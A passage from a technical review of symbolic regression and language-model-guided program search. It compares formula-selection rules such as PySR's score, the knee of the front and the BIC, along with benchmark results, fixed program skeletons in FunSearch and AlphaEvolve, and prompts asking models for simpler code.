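For the five-node formula, this gives ln(4/0.5)/2 = 2.08/2 = 1.04. Because of the logarithm, halving the loss from 10 to 5 counts as much as halving it from 0.4 to 0.2.

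PySR's default rule picks the formula with the highest score among those whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest. The lowest loss is 0.39, so the limit is 0.585. The formulas with 5, 9 and 15 nodes qualify, and PySR picks the one with 5.

The limit keeps PySR from choosing a simple formula that is much less accurate than the best one. If the three-node formula had a loss of 1 instead of 4, its score would be ln(10)/2 = 1.15, and the score of the five-node formula would drop to 0.35. PySR would then pick the three-node formula if it used the score alone, although that formula's loss is more than twice the lowest. With the limit, it still picks the five-node formula.

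Many researchers instead pick the knee, the point where the front bends most sharply. One way to find it is to rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, draw a straight line between the two ends of the front, and take the formula farthest below the line. In the example, this is also the formula with complexity 5. But the result depends on the ends of the front. If the constant formula had a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, rescaling would squeeze all the other losses close to zero and the knee would move to complexity 3, even though the formulas with three and five nodes had not changed.

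People may want different formulas for different purposes. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026), a study of patterns in the light of distant quasars, overrides PySR's own choice and takes two formulas from each front. It uses the one with the lowest loss for predictions and the one at the knee for the published tables.

Another option is to take the simplest formula within a tolerance, as Wang and colleagues did for their rock-paper-scissors programs. *LLM-PDESR* (2026), a system for finding differential equations, allows up to ten times the lowest error. Under this rule, the choice between two short formulas can depend on whether the search also found a long one. In the example, the limit would be 3.9, so the three-node formula would narrowly miss it and the rule would pick the five-node one. If the search had never found the 15-node formula, the lowest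 loss would be 0.4 and the limit 4, so the rule would pick the three-node formula, even though its loss is eight times that of the five-node one.

The BIC from the previous section can also choose from the front. For normally distributed errors, it becomes, apart from a constant,

BIC = n × ln(loss) + k × ln(n)

for n data points and k fitted constants. Suppose the five formulas have 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 constants. With 10 data points, the BIC picks complexity 5 by a hair. With 100 points and the same losses it picks 9, and with 10,000 it picks 15.

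The BIC can only be used to choose among the candidates supplied. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) fitted polynomials to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling and used the BIC to choose one. The chosen polynomial matched those 35 minutes closely but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. No polynomial except a constant levels off, so no criterion could have selected one that predicted long-term cooling well. PySR, which could use exponentials, found a formula that extrapolated better.

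Minimum description length makes a similar comparison in bits. With 100 data points, reducing the loss from 0.5 to 0.4 shortens the corrections by 50 × log2(0.5/0.4), or about 16 bits. With 8 symbols to choose from, the four extra nodes take 12 bits, and a common approximation puts the extra constant at half of log2(100), or about 3 bits. These additions total about 15 bits, so the nine-node formula has a slightly shorter description overall. With 16 symbols, the additions total about 19 bits, so the five-node formula has the shorter description. Having more operations allows more accidental fits, so it makes sense to require more evidence for each added node.

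### How noise misleads the rules

Measurement noise can make PySR drop a term that belongs in the true law. Suppose the nine-node formula in the example is the true law and random noise adds about 0.4 to every loss. Without the noise, the first four losses would be about 9.6, 3.6, 0.1 and almost zero. The five-node formula would be far outside PySR's limit, and PySR would pick the nine-node formula. With the noise, the nine-node formula reduces the loss only from 0.5 to 0.4. Its score is 0.06, so PySR picks the five-node formula.

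When data are scarce, noise can also lead PySR to choose a formula that is too long. Suppose the five-node formula is the true one, but the 15-node formula has enough adjustable constants to fit the random errors and reaches a loss of 0.1. PySR's limit, which guards against stopping too early, is then 0.15. Only the 15-node formula falls within it, so PySR picks that one. Score alone would have favoured the five-node formula here, because the 15-node formula scores only 0.23. Computing the losses on data the search has not used is a better remedy, because a formula that fits the random errors in one sample will not predict those in another.

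Knowledge of the subject can reveal errors that measures of accuracy and complexity miss. *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026) looks for laws that relate the stretching of a material to the forces in it. Textbook models appear at the simple end of the front, with three and five nodes, and the chosen formula has 16. Another accurate formula on the front overfits the noise and violates the Drucker criterion, a stability condition for materials. Simulations that use this formula could produce physically impossible behaviour.

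### Formulas proposed by language models

A language model can propose formulas that make sense for the subject, such as an exponential for something that decays. But it also tends to add terms when asked to improve a formula, so it matters whether the surrounding system accounts for complexity.

LLM-SR (2024) has a similar design to FunSearch. The language model writes each formula as a Python function with adjustable constants, and a multi-island search keeps the functions that fit the data best. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-SR as guided by feedback from the data. As in FunSearch, complexity is used at most to break ties, which are rare because the errors are real-valued.

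In LaSR (2024), a language model describes in words what successful formulas have in common, and these descriptions guide new proposals. LaSR combines the model's proposals with PySR's evolutionary search, so, like PySR, it keeps the best formula at each level of complexity.

Song, Cai and colleagues (2025) present IdeaSearchFitter in *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression*. One model call produces a short rationale and a rough formula, and a second turns the rough formula into an expression that a computer can evaluate. A numerical routine then fits the constants. The search ranks formulas only by how well they fit. The system uses the number of nodes afterwards, when it reports a Pareto front with the rationale for each formula. Song and colleagues describe the search as jointly optimising accuracy, complexity and interpretability, but in their procedure any pressure towards short formulas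 during the search has to come from the prompt or the model's own tendencies.

Several systems from 2026 use complexity earlier. *LLM-PDESR* puts three formulas from the front into each prompt: the most accurate, the simplest and one in between. This gives the model an example of a simple solution, even when that solution fits badly. *EvoMO-SR* treats error and node count as two objectives throughout the search. At the end, the user can choose the formula at the knee of the front, the simplest one or the most accurate one.

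In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), the language model plans the search and PySR produces the formulas. Fixed rules then select which formulas to keep by their error, complexity and stability. *LLM-ODE* (2026), which searches for equations that describe how systems change over time, also builds a front of formulas that trade off complexity against error. In the early steps, its front contained substantially more formulas than PySR's, so users have more options if they must stop the search early.

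### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark can score a formula on how well it predicts, how long it is, or whether it is the formula that produced the data. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

SRBench, the main benchmark for the field, compared 14 methods in 2021. Aldeia and colleagues' update compares 25 methods on 24 datasets, 12 of which come from physics and astronomy. For each of those 12, they show the accepted law, or an established model where no law is known, next to the front of formulas that the methods found. In almost every case, no method found a formula both smaller and more accurate than the accepted one. Only one method recovered a known law exactly. The table gives the closest formula from the front for four of the laws. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

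| Law | Data points | Closest formula found | R² | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt (brightness of pulsating stars) | 26 | −0.94 · log P | 0.97 | 3 |
| Hubble (speed of receding galaxies) | 32 | 0.090 + D | 0.86 | 3 |
| Kepler (orbital periods) | 6 | 1.98 · tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Newton (gravity) | 30 | 0.34 · m₁/(0.83m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13 | 0.90 | 16 |

The Leavitt formula matches the known law. The Kepler formula fits the data perfectly but is wrong because its tanh function levels off. It predicts that orbital periods stop growing far from the Sun, whereas in Kepler's law they grow as distance to the power 1.5. The gravity formula leaves out distance.

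Aldeia and colleagues made some laws harder to find by rescaling every variable to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A straight line stays straight after this rescaling, so Leavitt's and Hubble's laws remain short formulas. Kepler's power law does not, because it needs extra constants to undo the rescaling. The Kepler data also covered only six planets, and the researchers held back a quarter of the data for testing, so almost any smooth curve would fit.

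Recovery rates are much higher on the Feynman problems, a set of formulas taken mainly from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Song and colleagues tested 120 of them and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to a tenth of the target's.

| Method | Recovered without noise | Recovered with the most noise |
|---|---|---|
| IdeaSearchFitter | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| AI Feynman | 53.3% | 0.8% |
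| PySR | 48.3% | 25.8% |
| Operon | 20.8% | 0.0% |

Operon is a fast genetic programming system that tends to produce long formulas. IdeaSearchFitter's lead is large, but its language model received the names and units of the variables and has probably read the formulas in textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues found that when a language model works on Feynman problems, the error drops suddenly within the first few attempts, which looks more like recall than search. For the same reason, *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) avoids testing language models on the older benchmarks.

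Kahlmeyer and colleagues kept their 1,000 test formulas secret. PySR recovered 29% of them, and an older genetic programming tool called gplearn recovered 5%. Three other methods, including Operon, recovered none. All ran with default settings, so tuning might have helped. In a separate test on Feynman problems, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. On a selection of 40 Feynman formulas, PySR recovered at least 96%, so a recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing which problems are in the test.

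They also measured how much of the true formula each answer contained, by dividing the number of subexpressions the two formulas share by the number of distinct subexpressions across both. If the true formula is (x + y) · z and the answer is (x + y) + z, they share x, y, z and x + y out of six in total, which gives 0.67. PySR averaged 0.49. Plain linear regression, which cannot represent most of the formulas, got 0.25, well above Operon's 0.13. Long wrong formulas score badly because each subexpression that isn't in the true formula increases the total without adding to the shared count.

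Shojaee and colleagues designed the 239 problems in LLM-SRBench so that language models couldn't solve them by recalling known equations. In 111 of them, they rearranged a Feynman formula to solve for a different variable. The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer had the same form as the true equation, ignoring the constants, and it agreed with human judges in 94.6% of 130 cases. The table shows results for two systems that use GPT-4o mini as the language model. "Fits" means that every test prediction was within 10% of the true value.

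| System | Rearranged: right form | Rearranged: fits | Materials science: right form | Materials science: fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | 31.5% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 88.3% |
| LaSR | 6.3% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 72.0% |

In each group, one system fitted the data more often and the other found the right form more often. LaSR keeps a Pareto front of accuracy and complexity, but this did not consistently help it find the right form. The two systems differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show what the front contributed.

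Later papers often report only prediction accuracy, with a stricter tolerance. In Shojaee and colleagues' test, LLM-SR with the small model Llama 3.1 8B fitted 67% of the chemistry problems to within 10%. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports that it fitted 17% to within 1%. The figures come from separate runs, and the later run had much larger average errors, so the tolerance explains only part of the drop. L2G-SR, which learns how to guide a language model's search, had the best results on all five groups of problems with both of the small models tested. *A-SR* (2026), which divides the work among several agents, has more mixed results that depend on the language model. In *RISR* (2026), a version of the system that searched for formulas with the language model alone fitted 7.75% of problems to within 1% and none to within 0.1%.

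These studies use small language models, far weaker than the best of 2026, so the 31.5% rate of finding the right form is not an upper limit. But using a language model does not guarantee better predictions. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* reports that, on Feynman problems, plain PySR got 92% of test predictions within 10%, while LLM-SR got 89% and used about 2.2 million tokens per search. LLM-SR had the lower average squared error, 0.051 against 0.104, so neither was clearly better.

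On measured data with no known law, the sizes differ more than the errors. Song and colleagues compared formulas for the brightness of a supernova over time:

| Method | Nodes | Error on held-back data |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 15 | 0.0146 |
| IdeaSearchFitter | 22 | 0.0144 |
| Operon | 120 | 0.0058 |

The 22-node formula has one term for the rise before the peak and another for the slower decay after it, so each constant has a meaning. PySR's formula is shorter but contains the cosine of time inside an exponential, for which Song and colleagues see no physical reason. The two formulas have almost equal errors, so anyone choosing by node count would prefer PySR's. Operon's formula has less than half their error, but at 120 nodes it is hardly readable.

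Some newer methods aim directly for small formulas. *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (2026) presents one such method. As noise increased, the length and accuracy of its formulas stayed about the same, while those of several neural methods became longer and less accurate. On datasets without a known law, its formulas had a complexity of at most 10 but reached an R² of only about 0.56.

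### Whether the simplest accurate formula is the true one

The best argument for trusting short formulas is that there are few of them. With 8 symbols, there are at most 8^5, or about 33,000, formulas with five nodes, but up to 35 trillion with 15. Suppose one wrong formula in a million fits the data well by luck. Then probably no wrong five-node formula fits, but up to 35 million wrong 15-node formulas do. When a short formula fits many precise measurements, the fit is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. Adjustable constants weaken the argument, because they can be tuned to make a wrong formula fit the data better.

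Some evidence suggests that simpler formulas extrapolate better. Song and colleagues searched for formulas describing how momentum is shared among the particles inside a proton. They used data at energies from 2 to 5 GeV and tested the formulas at 100 GeV. For one type of particle, the error measure was 37 for IdeaSearchFitter's compact formula and 129 for PySR's, which contained deeply nested functions. Making PySR's formulas more complex sometimes reduced the error on the training data but raised it at 100 GeV. However, IdeaSearchFitter's prompts also contained physical theory about how the quantities change with energy, so simplicity may not be the main reason for its advantage.

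The argument fails when the data can't distinguish a simple formula from a slightly longer true one. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, these equal 10,000 and about 10,004.6, a difference of less than 0.05%. With ordinary measurement noise, every rule that rewards simplicity would choose x², although the logarithm might be the scientifically interesting part. Measurements at small x would reveal the logarithm, so where the data are collected can matter more than the selection rule.

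*From Data to Laws* (2026) shows that wrong formulas can score almost as well as the true one. Like Schmidt and Lipson, it looks for quantities that stay constant while a system moves, and measures how much each candidate varies. For a simple oscillator, the true energy formula has a complexity of about 7. Formulas with a complexity of 2 or 3 varied by only about 0.001, and the search also found longer trigonometric formulas that appeared even more constant than the best short ones. The true formula was near the front, but it was neither the simplest nor the best-scoring. For a harder system, the Hénon–Heiles model of a star moving in a galaxy, the exact formula had a complexity of 18 and a measured variation of zero. Formulas with a complexity of 5 to 10 varied by about 0.001, so a user with a tolerance of 0.001 would have stopped at one of these shorter, wrong formulas.

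What counts as simple also depends on the available operations. In the false Kepler formula, tanh counts as one node. Without it, the search would have to build the same curve from exponentials, for instance as (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1), which takes 13 nodes instead of the two in tanh(x). The false formula looks simple partly because the search was allowed to use tanh. Removing operations that make no sense for the subject is an easy way to prevent this, but it requires knowing something about the law in advance.

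For most evolved programs, there is no true program to recover. No hidden packing rule generated the items in a packing problem, so a short rule that packs well is not evidence of an underlying law. The rock-paper-scissors programs of Wang and colleagues are closer to equations in physics, because some process does produce each player's moves. But that process may be too complicated for any short program to capture, in which case the simplest accurate program is at best a useful summary of it.

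## Fixing part of the program in advance

In symbolic regression, people restrict the answer by choosing which operations a formula may contain. In LLM-guided program search, they can go further and write most of the program themselves. The search cannot change this part, called the skeleton. A skeleton leaves readers much less evolved code to study, but it also limits the search to programs that fit it.

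### A skeleton for bin packing

For bin packing, the skeleton does everything except choose between bins. A minimal version looks like this:

```python
def pack(items, capacity):
    free = np.full(len(items), capacity)       # one bin per item is always enough
    for item in items:
        fits = np.flatnonzero(free >= item)    # bins with enough room
        scores = priority(item, free[fits])    # the only evolved part
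        free[fits[np.argmax(scores)]] -= item  # use the highest-scoring bin
    return np.sum(free < capacity)             # number of bins used
```

The evolved function is given only bins with room for the item, so no version of it can overfill one. Google's job scheduler has the same safeguard. Novikov and colleagues explain that the scheduler first lists the machines that can run a job, and the evolved rule only ranks them. A bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that cannot run it.

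The reader also knows what the evolved function is for before reading a line of it. It ranks bins for one item, and only the order matters. That helps even when the code looks arbitrary. One short FunSearch rule, printed by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, takes an item of size i and a bin with b units free and computes 1.56b − i − 4 ln b + 0.16. It replaces any result above i with 0.56i, and returns the negative. The constants explain nothing, but a reader can try an item of size 40 and look at the order:

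| Space the item would leave | Preference |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 units | First, tightest fit preferred |
| 22 units or more | Second, all tied |
| 10 to 21 units | Last |

The rule either fills a bin almost completely or leaves enough room for another item. It packs slightly worse than FunSearch's best rule for the same data, but better than best fit. The strategy in some other short functions is harder to work out.

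The function's header also restricts the evolved code, because it determines the code's inputs. In bin packing, the code receives the current item and the free space but not the earlier items. For the Weibull data, Romera-Paredes and colleagues also excluded functions that used the number of bins, because they wanted rules that would work on longer sequences than those in the search.

### FunSearch without its skeleton

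Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested how much the skeleton helps by searching for an admissible set, an object that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Their target, I(15, 10), consists of vectors with 15 coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, of which exactly ten are non-zero. No two vectors may have the same ten non-zero positions. There are 3,003 ways to choose ten positions out of 15, so a full set has 3,003 vectors. Any three vectors must also have some coordinate where their values are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2.

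They ran the complete system and four reduced versions five times each:

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt, not two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, with the same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

The counts alone are weak evidence, because a method that succeeds 40% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about 8% of cases. But the sets were also far smaller on average without the skeleton, and the researchers single out the skeleton and the evolution of prompts as particularly critical.

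The name "no skeleton" is slightly misleading, because this version kept the greedy loop and the validity checks. The evolved code had to return an ordered list of all the candidate vectors instead of scoring one vector at a time. A program could still define its own priority function and sort by it, so all the earlier solutions remained possible. However, the language model's task was harder, with more code to write and more ways to get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that scoring one vector is easier for the model than ordering all of them. It does not show how FunSearch would do if it had to write the whole program, and it did not measure whether the skeleton made the results easier to read.

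The skeleton for I(15, 10) also built in a symmetry that the researchers had noticed in the code for the 12-coordinate set. It treated each vector as five groups of three coordinates and allowed seven patterns per group. That leaves 2,432 candidates, compared with about 3.1 million vectors with ten non-zero coordinates. Without the symmetry, FunSearch did not find a full set of this size.

Random changes to the code made some progress inside this skeleton. When the researchers used them in place of the language model, every run fell at least 240 vectors short of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs. The result was still better than they had expected, and they partly credit the skeleton.

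### Backbones for programming contests

A skeleton can be far longer than the bin packing loop. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) applied FunSearch to Hash Code, a team contest that Google used to run. Each round set a planning problem that nobody could solve exactly in reasonable time, such as timing a city's traffic lights. For each problem, the researchers wrote a greedy program, usually about 200 lines long, which they called a backbone. FunSearch evolved only the function that scores the possible next steps.

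The backbones never reached the top 1% of teams with simple scoring functions, but with evolved ones they did so in all eight online qualifying rounds from 2015 to 2022, and beat the best human team in five. Two hours of search would have been enough to reach the final in six of the eight rounds.

Many of these problems involve more than one kind of choice. In the 2015 round, about arranging servers in a data centre, the program has to decide which server to place next and which group to assign it to. FunSearch evolves a single function, so the backbone passes it a true-or-false value that indicates which choice to score. This works, but two separate functions would be clearer, because a reader has to work out two rules from one piece of code.

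Nor does a backbone keep the evolved part short. On one input from the 2018 round, which was about dispatching self-driving cars, the score rose as follows:

| Scoring function | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting version, which takes the first feasible ride | 3,528,556 |
| After two hours | 11,739,630 |
| Final version | 12,296,845 |

The two-hour version is short and easy to explain, since it prefers rides that start near the car. The final version has dozens of lines of bonuses and penalties. One comment describes sorting the rides by distance, but the code only reverses their order. Another line appears to add 2,000 points but has no effect, because it uses a comparison instead of an assignment. The short version already had 94% of the total improvement. The remaining 6% can decide who wins a contest, but the two-hour version is better for someone who wants to understand the rule.

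The safety of a skeleton also depends on preventing the evolved code from changing its data. When Veličković and colleagues tried the method on a more recent AtCoder contest, they had the skeleton repeatedly overwrite some of its data so that evolved functions could not tamper with it. This slowed the program, and they removed the protection for the final evaluation.

### Starting, improving and perturbing

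Greedy construction is only one structure that people can fix. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, divide an optimisation program into three evolved functions, each with a set job. One generates a starting solution, one improves a given solution, and one perturbs a solution by a given amount. A fixed loop combines them:

1. Generate several starting solutions, improve each of them and keep the best.
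2. Perturb the best solution, strongly at first, and improve the result.
3. Keep the new solution if it is at least as good as the old one.
4. Repeat with weaker and weaker perturbations, then start again with a strong one.

This is a form of basin-hopping, an established method for problems with many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. The strong perturbations let the search escape a local optimum, and the weak ones help it refine what it has found.

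Kravatskiy and colleagues built this design on GigaEvo, an open-source system that normally evolves one program that does everything, and compared it with GigaEvo on two tasks. One task was to fit 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The other, based on the second autocorrelation inequality, was to find a function that makes a certain ratio as large as possible. The table gives the average of three runs.

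| Task | One program | Three functions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the outer hexagon (lower is better) | 3.9309 | 3.9261 | 0.009 |
| Autocorrelation ratio (higher is better) | 0.9430 | 0.9494 | 0.049 |

The best packing had a side of 3.9245, which set a new record and was shorter than AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. The same code also found record packings of 12, 15 and 16 hexagons, although the search had used only 11. GigaEvo's best single program produced overlapping hexagons when given more than 11. On the autocorrelation problem, the best evolved program reached 0.9512, short of AlphaEvolve's 0.9610.

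As in the FunSearch experiment, the new design changed two things at once. It split the code into parts and supplied a good search method, basin-hopping, that the single program would have had to invent. Testing the single program with basin-hopping as a ready-made routine would show how much the split itself contributes.

Kravatskiy and colleagues also say that the modular structure makes programs easier for people and language models to interpret and debug. They did not test this on readers, but their own edits give it some indirect support. An expert changed the optimiser, the penalty weights and a few limits inside the improving function, and the edited program set further records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. On the autocorrelation problem, the expert adapted the improving function to much finer functions and started it from AlphaEvolve's solution, which raised the record from 0.9610 to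 0.9626. A separate improving function has the practical benefit that it can start from someone else's solution.

Gemini 3 Pro did less well as an editor. When the researchers asked it to adjust constants and settings, its changes to the single program led to overlapping hexagons, while its changes to the three-function program only worsened the packing, to 3.9270. The modular structure may have limited the damage, but it did not help the model choose good values. In preliminary runs, the researchers also tried code complexity as an extra axis of the archive but dropped it after finding no benefit.

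### What a skeleton rules out

FunSearch's cap set skeleton computes every priority before it picks the first vector, so the evolved function cannot take into account which vectors are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that the method works so well despite this restriction. They tried letting programs use the current state in more sophisticated ways, but the results were no better. The restriction may hurt results more in bin packing, where the evolved function keeps no record of earlier items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite earlier work in which rules that keep such a record outperformed best fit.

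AlphaEvolve removed many of these limits by evolving whole files instead of single functions. Users put special comments around each block that the system may change, and the rest of the code serves as the skeleton. They can still mark one small function, as for the scheduling rule, or mark nearly all of the code.

Novikov and colleagues tested the effect of fixing part of the program in a search for faster ways to multiply matrices. The starting program was a standard numerical optimiser. Averaged over three runs, AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when it could change only the loss function, which measures how far a candidate is from a correct method, than when it could change the whole program. In one successful search, 15 successive edits altered the optimiser, the starting values, the loss function and the ranges of the settings. A skeleton that fixed any of these would have prevented some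 of those edits.

Those edits also added 150 lines to the program, including several kinds of random noise and penalties that change over time. The extra code matters little for matrix multiplication, because the end result is a multiplication method that anyone can check exactly without reading the program that found it. It would matter more in a scheduling rule, which engineers have to maintain.

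A mathematician may also learn nothing useful from reading larger evolved programs. For many of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs that each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. The final construction often came from several programs run in succession, so no single program describes it. A FunSearch priority function and its skeleton, by contrast, generate the whole object. Novikov and colleagues suspect that such constructor functions suit highly symmetric solutions, which short programs can describe, and that evolved search programs suit other solutions.

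### How much the human formulation contributes

If people write most of the program, they deserve some of the credit for the result. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examines how much elaborate search adds. Its simplest method sends a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. A second method shows the model a few programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that ran successfully in the previous round.

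They compared two simple methods, repeated sampling and sampling in rounds, with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have decided some of these results. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Xu and colleagues similarly found that plain refinement outscored ShinkaEvolve on a small budget.

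Changing the problem's formulation made a much bigger difference. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to find the lowest possible upper bound on a constant in an uncertainty inequality, which limits how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can both be. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by combining four polynomials. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered this to 0.3521 with the same formulation. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight of them. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods all reached 0.3482, about 20 times the improvement from search alone.

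Expert advice in the prompt also affected the results. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in all three runs with its usual advice, but in only one of three without it. The same advice made both simple methods worse, perhaps because its writers designed it around ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

These experiments changed the mathematical objects and the advice but not the division between fixed and evolved code, so they do not directly measure how much a skeleton harms results. They do show that a result can depend more on how people set up the problem than on the search method. The Hash Code backbones also differed in how well they performed before any evolution. The 2022 backbone ranked above 90% of teams, while the 2018 one ranked below 80% of them.

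Gideoni and colleagues attribute better results to a larger search space, and they support this by deliberately shrinking some spaces. When they limited the circles to a maximum radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at a total radius of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the limit. FunSearch's symmetric skeleton also shrank the space, by more than a thousandfold, but it made a full admissible set reachable. The radius limit excluded all good packings, which contain circles with a radius of about 0.13, whereas some full admissible sets have the symmetry that FunSearch imposed. On an open problem, nobody can be sure beforehand whether a restriction will exclude every good solution.

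## Asking the language model for simpler code during the search

A penalty or a tie-breaker can only favour programs that the language model has already written. If every reply is longer than the program it started from, the search has few short programs to choose from. The system can fix this by giving the model a program in the prompt and asking for a simpler version.

### How the request works

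The request acts as a mutation, because it turns one program into another that must then survive selection. Take rule D from the invented packing rules, which has 60 lines and 4.1% excess, and suppose the model's simplified version has 25 lines. The evaluator scores it like any other candidate. Whether it replaces rule D depends on its score and on the selection rule:

| Excess of the 25-line version | Must beat the parent's score | Shorter program wins ties | Penalty of 0.01 points per line |
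|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 4.1% | Rejected | Kept | Kept |
| 4.2% | Rejected | Rejected | Kept |

Prompting the language model for simpler code can produce shorter programs, but the search also needs a selection rule that takes account of length to keep them. A rule that requires a higher score discards a program that does exactly what its parent did in fewer lines. Simonides (2026), in *Prompting strategies for mutation and crossover operators in LLM based evolutionary algorithms*, notes that LLaMEA, which evolves whole optimisation algorithms, commonly keeps only programs that outperform their parents.

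Asking for simpler code also takes a model call and an evaluation for each simplification, which a penalty doesn't. The model may then put the removed code back when it is next asked for an improvement, as happened with many of the deleted lines in EvoTrace.

Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) searches with five fixed prompts. Two ask the language model to combine programs, and three ask it to modify a single program, one of them by simplifying it. According to Simonides, EoH uses all five in every round, so it asks for simpler code whether or not the programs have grown.

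### Comparing prompts in LLaMEA

*BLADE* (van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest comparison of whole searches. It compares five versions of LLaMEA that differ only in their mix of three prompts. One prompt said "Refine the strategy of the selected algorithm to improve it", another said "Refine and simplify the selected algorithm to improve it", and the third asked for a new algorithm unlike the earlier ones. Each version had ten runs of 100 programs with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

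The task was black-box optimisation. A program's score, from 0 to 1, was the area over its convergence curve, which is higher when the program finds good points early. The final test used 50 functions that were not used in the search.

Code stayed small in both versions that included the simplifying prompt. These versions also seemed to produce better programs than the plain "refine" prompt, but this conclusion comes from plots, not a statistical test. The selection rule may have helped keep the code short. In each round, four programs produced 12 new ones, and the best four of the 12 replaced the parents even if the parents had scored higher. A simplified program could therefore survive without outscoring its parent.

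Van Stein and colleagues then compared the best program from each version with the others and with CMA-ES, a leading optimiser designed by people. The program from the version with all three prompts performed best. They also describe two other versions as strong, one that only asked for new algorithms and one that combined this request with "refine". All three strong versions asked for new algorithms, and the version that only asked for simplification was not among them. Simplifying may improve the typical result, but the best programs also need new ideas.

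Another experiment with LLaMEA shows how easily the simplifying prompt can get too much credit. Researchers ran six variants five times each, using OpenAI's o4-mini model and ten test functions with five variables:

| Variant | Prompts | Programs carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simplify | Several |
| 2 | New algorithm | Several |
| 3 | Simplify, new algorithm | Several |
| 4 | Simplify, new algorithm | One, replaced only by a better program |
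| 5 | Adaptive | Several |
| 6 | Adaptive | One, replaced only by a better program |

Variant 4 had the best scores and varied least between runs. Its code also did not bloat, while other variants' code often grew without a matching gain. Neither its prompts nor its selection rule can explain the result alone, because variant 3 used the same two prompts and did much worse, and variant 6 also kept its single best program and did worse. No variant combined that selection rule with a plain "refine" prompt and requests for new algorithms, so the results don't show what simplification added.

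Unlike variant 3, variant 4 carried only one program forward and never lost its best one. Results in *AdaEva* (2026), which tests ways to reduce the computation LLaMEA's evaluations need, suggest that carrying one program forward is not an advantage in itself. At one checkpoint, a search with ten programs averaged 0.474 and a search with one averaged 0.464, with overlapping ranges. Both always kept their best programs. Variant 4 therefore probably benefited more from never losing its best program than from having only one.

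### What a single request does

To separate the prompt's effect from that of the rest of the search, Simonides took programs from finished LLaMEA runs, applied one prompt to each and compared the result with the original. Simonides tested ten prompts, running roughly 300 trials of each prompt with each of two language models. The table shows three of them. "Broken" is the share of working programs that stopped working after the change, and the score change is an average over seven bands of starting score.

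| Model | Request | Score change | Broken | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Refine | −0.231 | 48% | +37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Refine and simplify | +0.007 | 18% | −5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct mistakes | +0.027 | 17% | +13% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Refine | −0.218 | 59% | +67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Refine and simplify | −0.030 | 21% | +17% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Correct mistakes | −0.247 | 63% | −37% |

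Adding the word "simplify" to the request made a large difference with both models, but it did not reliably shorten the code. Gemini's programs shrank slightly on average, while Qwen's grew by 17%, compared with 67% under the plain request.

Most of the simplifying prompt's advantage in score seems to come from breaking fewer programs. A broken program scores zero, so it loses all of its parent's score. For parents scoring about 0.56, Gemini's failure rates imply an average loss of 0.27 under "refine" and 0.10 under "refine and simplify", a difference of 0.17, compared with a measured difference of 0.185. The simplifying prompt may therefore have raised scores by leading to smaller, safer edits, without producing better algorithms. The request to correct mistakes also led to smaller, safer edits with Gemini, even though it made the code longer.

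Shorter code was not in itself less likely to break. Qwen's programs shrank most when the prompt asked it to correct mistakes, but 63% of those that had worked stopped working.

The simplifying prompt did less well in complete searches. Simonides ran LLaMEA 48 times with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using eight methods of choosing among the ten prompts, and counted how often each prompt produced a new best program:

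| Request | New best, all uses | New best, once the record exceeded 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Refine and simplify | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Correct mistakes | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Combine two programs | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Combine two programs and simplify | 3.6% | 2.3% |

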